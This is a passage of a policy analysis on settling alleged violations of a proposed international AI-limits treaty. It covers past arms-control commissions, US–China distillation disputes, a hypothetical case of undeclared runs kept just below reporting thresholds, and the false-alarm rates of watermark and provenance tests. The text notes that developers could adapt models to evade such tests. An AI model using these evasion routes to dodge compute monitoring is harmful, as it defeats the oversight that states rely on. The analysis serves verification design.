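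Agreed measuring methods help only with disputes about measurement, such as the 150-kiloton dispute. No instrument could have settled the meaning of a "light" missile, so the parties needed the power to add a definition. Neither measuring methods nor a new definition would have moved the Soviets at Krasnoyarsk, where the facts and the rule were fairly clear. Resolving that dispute required a Soviet government that wanted the next treaty enough to admit a mistake.

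A dispute body should probably have both technical staff and a way to issue agreed interpretations. Its designers can't make governments cooperate, but they can give them more reason to by tying cooperation to something both sides want. Graybeal warned against linking one compliance dispute to another, because a minor dispute can then hold up a major one. Washington's link between the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute and a new arms treaty worked better, though only after Soviet priorities had changed.

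### Which bodies still function in 2026

The IAEA and the OPCW still have inspectors, councils and functioning decision-making rules, although Iran cut back the IAEA's access after the June 2025 bombing. The Iran deal's Joint Commission no longer has a role. The CTBT organisation runs its monitoring network but can't order an inspection.

All four US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions described above no longer exist. The Standing Consultative Commission ended with the ABM Treaty in 2002, the START I commission in 2009, the INF commission in 2019 and the New START commission when that treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Trump administration refused the next day to keep observing New START's limits. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff wrote in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that it was unclear whether Washington and Moscow had even an informal understanding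 about adding warheads.

The United States now pursues some of its risk-reduction goals through talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. China takes part in those talks but never had a standing commission of this kind with the United States. Scher and colleagues want the two governments to lead an AI agreement, so its negotiators would have to build the habit of consulting privately on technical questions almost from scratch.

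## Judging an alleged AI violation

The United States and China already have a dispute of the kind an AI commission would have to settle. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing American technology. US officials said Moonshot had secretly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale to build its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI experts objected that the officials had shown no evidence. A Moonshot employee joked about training a frontier model in 15 days, noting that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

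Those dates don't necessarily rule out distillation. Pre-training a frontier model usually takes months, but a developer with a nearly finished model could add a distillation stage quickly. With 1,000 H100s, it could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 billion tokens of a teacher's text in about a day, if it had already collected the text.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice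 and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). No international body can compare the accusers' records of accounts and queries with the training records held by the accused.

### Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party can raise a concern about another by notifying that party, the Director-General of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues shortened this to five, and think even that may be too slow for AI.

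If the accuser isn't satisfied with the answer, it can ask the council to rule and to order a challenge inspection. The council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions. If the council finds a violation, it can impose penalties such as extra monitoring, or recommend "protective actions" (sabotage or military strikes) under Article XII. The draft sets no deadline for the council's own ruling.

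The procedure could work well against a third country, which has no vote on the council. But in a dispute between the United States and China, the accused could use its veto to block the inspection, the finding and the penalty.

Article XII offers a dangerous way around the deadlock, because it lets a party act alone if it has "credible evidence" that another is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The party should try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. Because Article II presumes that any unauthorized run above the limits aims at superintelligence, a blocked accuser could turn an unresolved question about one run into a legal argument for sabotage. The accused could complain that this was a misuse of Article XII, but the accuser could in turn veto a finding of misuse. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments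 to wait for a ruling.

The draft is also unclear about who decides whether a run was post-training or new development. This matters because a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is legal with approval if it pre-trains a new model but illegal if it is post-training. In practice, the American and Chinese inspectors decide for declared runs, since either can withhold approval, but nobody clearly has the authority to classify undeclared ones. The draft lets the technical body interpret the boundaries of restricted research but not the training limits, so the council would have to decide, subject to its vetoes.

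If a developer copies half the layers of an open model, adds new ones and trains the result, it could reasonably count as either a new model or a fine-tuned one. A drafter could avoid most such arguments by applying the lower limit to any run that starts from trained parameters, and could let a technical panel rule on the rest.

### Other designs

Researchers have written much less about disputes than about verification, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave disputes out of their comparison. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests learning from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has binding arbitration. A WTO panel's report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing side can't veto it. That rule would solve the MIRI draft's biggest problem, but only while powerful members tolerate it. The United States blocked new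 judges for the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear cases.

Other proposals build the penalty into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking chip licences or having chips deactivate themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes governments jointly holding the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, which they can halt by withholding the keys. Finke plans for the less favourable case, in which there are no such keys and governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Keys would let governments respond quickly without bombing, but if they were mistaken about a violation, they could shut down systems that another country's hospitals depend on.

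*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the most useful procedure for handling unclear evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site closely, then use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they could demand a pause. The parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that nobody gains from a string of ambiguous violations.

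### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a laboratory sells access to a new model and keeps its parameters private. It declared 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training, for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and 5 × 10²² FLOP of post-training. Inspectors approved both. The model scores 147 on the parties' capability index, where models with that much training average 130, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

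Another state says the laboratory collected 50 billion tokens from a model in the sanctioned regime and trained on them in four undeclared runs. Each run would take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (5 × 10¹⁰ tokens) = 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the reporting threshold. 16 H100s could complete all four in 66 days. The laboratory replies that it used better data and a new agent scaffold.

The accuser invokes the post-training limit in Article IV and, as a fallback, Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). That phrase is vague enough to cover almost any good model, so the accuser would do better to rely on the numerical limit.

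The technical body asks the laboratory for its training logs, dated copies of the model, a list of data sources, the scaffold's code and the logs of every chip it owns. It also asks the accuser for account records, the teacher model's size and the key to its watermark.

*Tests of the model.* Evaluators replace the new scaffold with a standard one, and the score falls to 141. They then train a small model on a tenth of the declared data, using 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs about $9,000 in chip time. This model beats a comparison model trained on ordinary text by 4 points. If that gain holds at full size, the laboratory's two explanations account for 10 of the 17 extra points. A 17-point surplus should happen by chance in about one in 3,000 models, but the remaining 7-point surplus should happen in about one in 12, so the score alone no longer supports the accusation.

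Tests for distillation therefore matter more. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), student models trained on 1,000 examples inherited a teacher model's hidden mark even when only 50 of the examples were on the marked subject. The mark then appeared in 57 of 100 answers on that subject, well above the detection threshold of 22. It appeared in no answers on other subjects, so inspectors who asked only about those would have missed it.

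Investigators should also check other possible teacher models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that picked out the true relatives among 50 candidate models 96% of the time.

If the teacher's mark appears in the disputed model but not in the small model trained only on the declared data, AI-written text in that data is a less likely source of the mark. The small model might still have failed to learn it, however. *RedAct* (2026) recommends comparisons of this kind and treats a positive result as evidence of reuse, not proof. Not finding the mark in the disputed model would be weaker evidence against reuse, because a laboratory that expects inspectors might have adapted its model to evade the test. The test in *Stemma* (2026), for example, assumes that nobody has done this.

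The Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, and the accused state isn't a member. The state has 24 hours to open the site, and both governments must accept the inspectors. Meanwhile, officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site, but a copy of the model is hard to catch because it is only 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The inspectors find 16 H100s without logs, and saved copies of the model from four training runs on the teacher model's text.

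*The finding.* Everyone now agrees on what happened, but the verdict still depends on the rule.

| Rule | What inspectors establish | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit for each run, as in the MIRI draft | Four runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | No clear violation |
| Compute limit for all post-training together | 8.6 × 10²² FLOP | Failure to report, but no banned training |
| The same limit, counting the teacher's writing | 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP | Banned, by a margin of 6% |
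| Capability ceiling of 140 | A score of 147, give or take 4 | Violation, however the laboratory did it |
| Purpose clause | Internal plans and staff interviews | Violation if the laboratory aimed to exceed the ceiling |

The 6% margin assumes a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. With 100 billion, the total would be 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is legal. The verdict under that rule therefore depends on the teacher's active parameter count, which is a trade secret held by a company in the accuser's own country.

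The capability ceiling gives the quickest answer because nobody has to prove distillation. It is also the harshest test, since the laboratory would be in violation even if its account of the data and scaffolding were true. The rule has to state which scaffold to use when measuring capability. With the standard scaffold, the score of 141 is too close to the ceiling of 140 for a confident finding.

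If the laboratory's only breach was failing to report the runs, it could report them late and move its 16 chips to a monitored facility. If the model itself is illegal, the laboratory should also withdraw it, which is possible because it never published the parameters. The state should face penalties only if it ordered the project or obstructed the inspection.

### Why most alarms would be false

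The invented case began with a specific accusation. Routine checks would produce far weaker ones. Suppose inspectors check 5,000 runs a year, of which 10 are violations, with a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of lawful runs. The test flags

10 × 0.9 + 4,990 × 0.02 = 9 + 99.8 ≈ 109 runs.

Only 9 of the 109 flagged sites, or about 8%, are in violation. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year per party, so inspectors couldn't visit every flagged site if most were in one country. For most flagged sites to be in violation, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.18%.

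A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 violations and 2 lawful runs flagged. But AI-written text in public data could cause false alarms in two different distillation tests. If half of the first test's false alarms recurred this way, about 51 lawful runs would still be flagged along with the 8 violations.

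A positive test result is much more convincing when other evidence already points to a violation. If account records lead inspectors to put the chance of a violation at 30% before they test a model, a positive result raises it to 95%. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) offers a test that reports a *p*-value to limit false accusations. The *p*-value is the chance that an innocent model would give such a result. Governments could easily mistake it for the chance that the model is innocent, which also depends on how common violations are.

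Computation records can raise false alarms too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that if inspectors assume efficient use of chips so that nobody can hide work, an honest but inefficient operator can't account for all the computation they expect. Suppose inspectors assume 50% utilization at a site with 1,000 H100s that really achieves 35%. After 30 days, 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP would seem to be missing, nearly four times the threshold of the post-training ban. The paper suggests assuming a utilization that operators can reach in practice, and helping them reach it.

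### The burden of proof

The MIRI draft requires "credible" information for a challenge inspection and credible evidence for protective actions. It doesn't specify how sure the council must be before it finds a violation. One standard for every step would be a mistake, because asking for logs does much less harm than seizing chips. The parties should act when the probability of a violation exceeds

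*w* ÷ (*w* + *m*),

where *w* is the cost of acting against an innocent party and *m* the cost of leaving a real violation alone.

If a needless request for records does a twentieth as much harm as a missed violation, inspectors should request records once the probability of a violation reaches about 5%. If a needless freeze does a quarter as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for a freeze is 20%. If a wrongful penalty does four times as much harm, the threshold for a penalty is 80%. Under these thresholds, a single routine flag, which puts the probability of a violation at 8%, would justify only a request for records. These ratios are invented, and governments would disagree about the right ones, but they could settle them before knowing who will be accused.

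The accuser should have to justify each step, but the accused holds most of the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that a party's refusal to cooperate could either create a presumption of violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or count as a separate violation. Treating it as a separate violation seems fairer, since a laboratory may have something legitimate to protect. Refusal would still need its own penalty, because otherwise a guilty party would do best to refuse.

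### Protecting secrets

Article X of the MIRI draft requires inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, without filtering. A laboratory accused in either country could therefore expect its methods to reach the other country's government. Drafters should exempt material collected during a dispute from this second requirement, so that governments receive only the findings.

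Inspectors often need only a yes or no answer, such as whether two files match, and even a few kilobytes of output could give away an algorithm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with tests that reveal only a yes or no, and widening access if the answer is unclear. The laboratory's own staff would look at the sensitive files first, and foreign inspectors would read code only late in the process.

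The accuser also needs protection, because its account records contain customers' conversations and anyone who learns its watermark key can remove the mark. Companies could leave sealed copies of the records and key with the technical body before any dispute begins, which would also stop an accuser from inventing a key that fits the suspect.

### Freezes and deadlines

The MIRI draft includes powers to pause a declared training run or switch off chips that can't be verified, but these don't deal well with a finished model. In the invented case, a useful freeze would stop further training on the model, publication of its parameters and its use in AI research, but let existing customers keep their access.

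Freezing only the disputed model is much cheaper than freezing a data centre. Idling 1,000 H100s for two weeks wastes about $600,000 of chip time, or $60 million a year if it happens for each of the 100 false alarms. Freezes should expire automatically unless the technical body renews them, and the parties should compensate laboratories they have wrongly stopped.

No realistic deadline can replace a freeze. The fastest route through the Iran deal's procedure took 65 days, almost exactly as long as the hypothetical laboratory needed for its four runs on 16 chips. With 1,000 H100s, the laboratory could repeat those runs in about 25 hours.

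Article XI gives the accused five days. An agreement could then give a technical panel 14 days to report and the council seven to respond, for a total of 26 days. The panel would need its own chips. Training the small comparison model takes 13 days on 16 H100s but only two days on 100. If the council can't agree, the panel's findings of fact should stand, even if governments keep their vetoes over penalties.

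The timetable also has to be shorter than the notice period for leaving the agreement. Finke recommends four months, roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the procedure is slower than the notice period, an accused state could give notice on the day of the accusation and leave before the verdict. The duty to cooperate with an open case should continue after withdrawal.

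### Records to keep from the first day

Most of the evidence in the invented case would have been lost if nobody had kept it from the beginning. An agreement should require the following:

- a log of every training run, however small, with the starting model, number of tokens, chips and dates;
- a copy of the model before and after each run of more than, say, 10²¹ FLOP;
- the source of all training data, including which model wrote any AI-generated part;
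- the code of any scaffold used in published test results;
- the random seeds, number formats and grouping of inputs, without which an honest rerun can give different results;
- test scores for existing models with known training computation, so that the parties agree in advance on what is surprisingly good.

Small developers could keep these records themselves and send the technical body only a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors could later use the hash to confirm that a log hasn't changed since the developer sent the code, but they would still have to compare the log with chip activity and interviews to check whether it was true to begin with.

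Customer records are harder to keep because they may contain medical details or business secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests deleting such data after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. In a distillation case, that could destroy the main evidence, since the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from April to June. Companies in the sanctioned regime could instead keep a year of output for only their heaviest users. This would need little storage, as 50 billion tokens of text take up about 200 gigabytes.

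The MIRI draft gives the parties 120 days to submit their first chip registers. Inspectors would struggle to judge anything that happened in that period, so the parties should suspend all training above the reporting threshold until the registers are complete.
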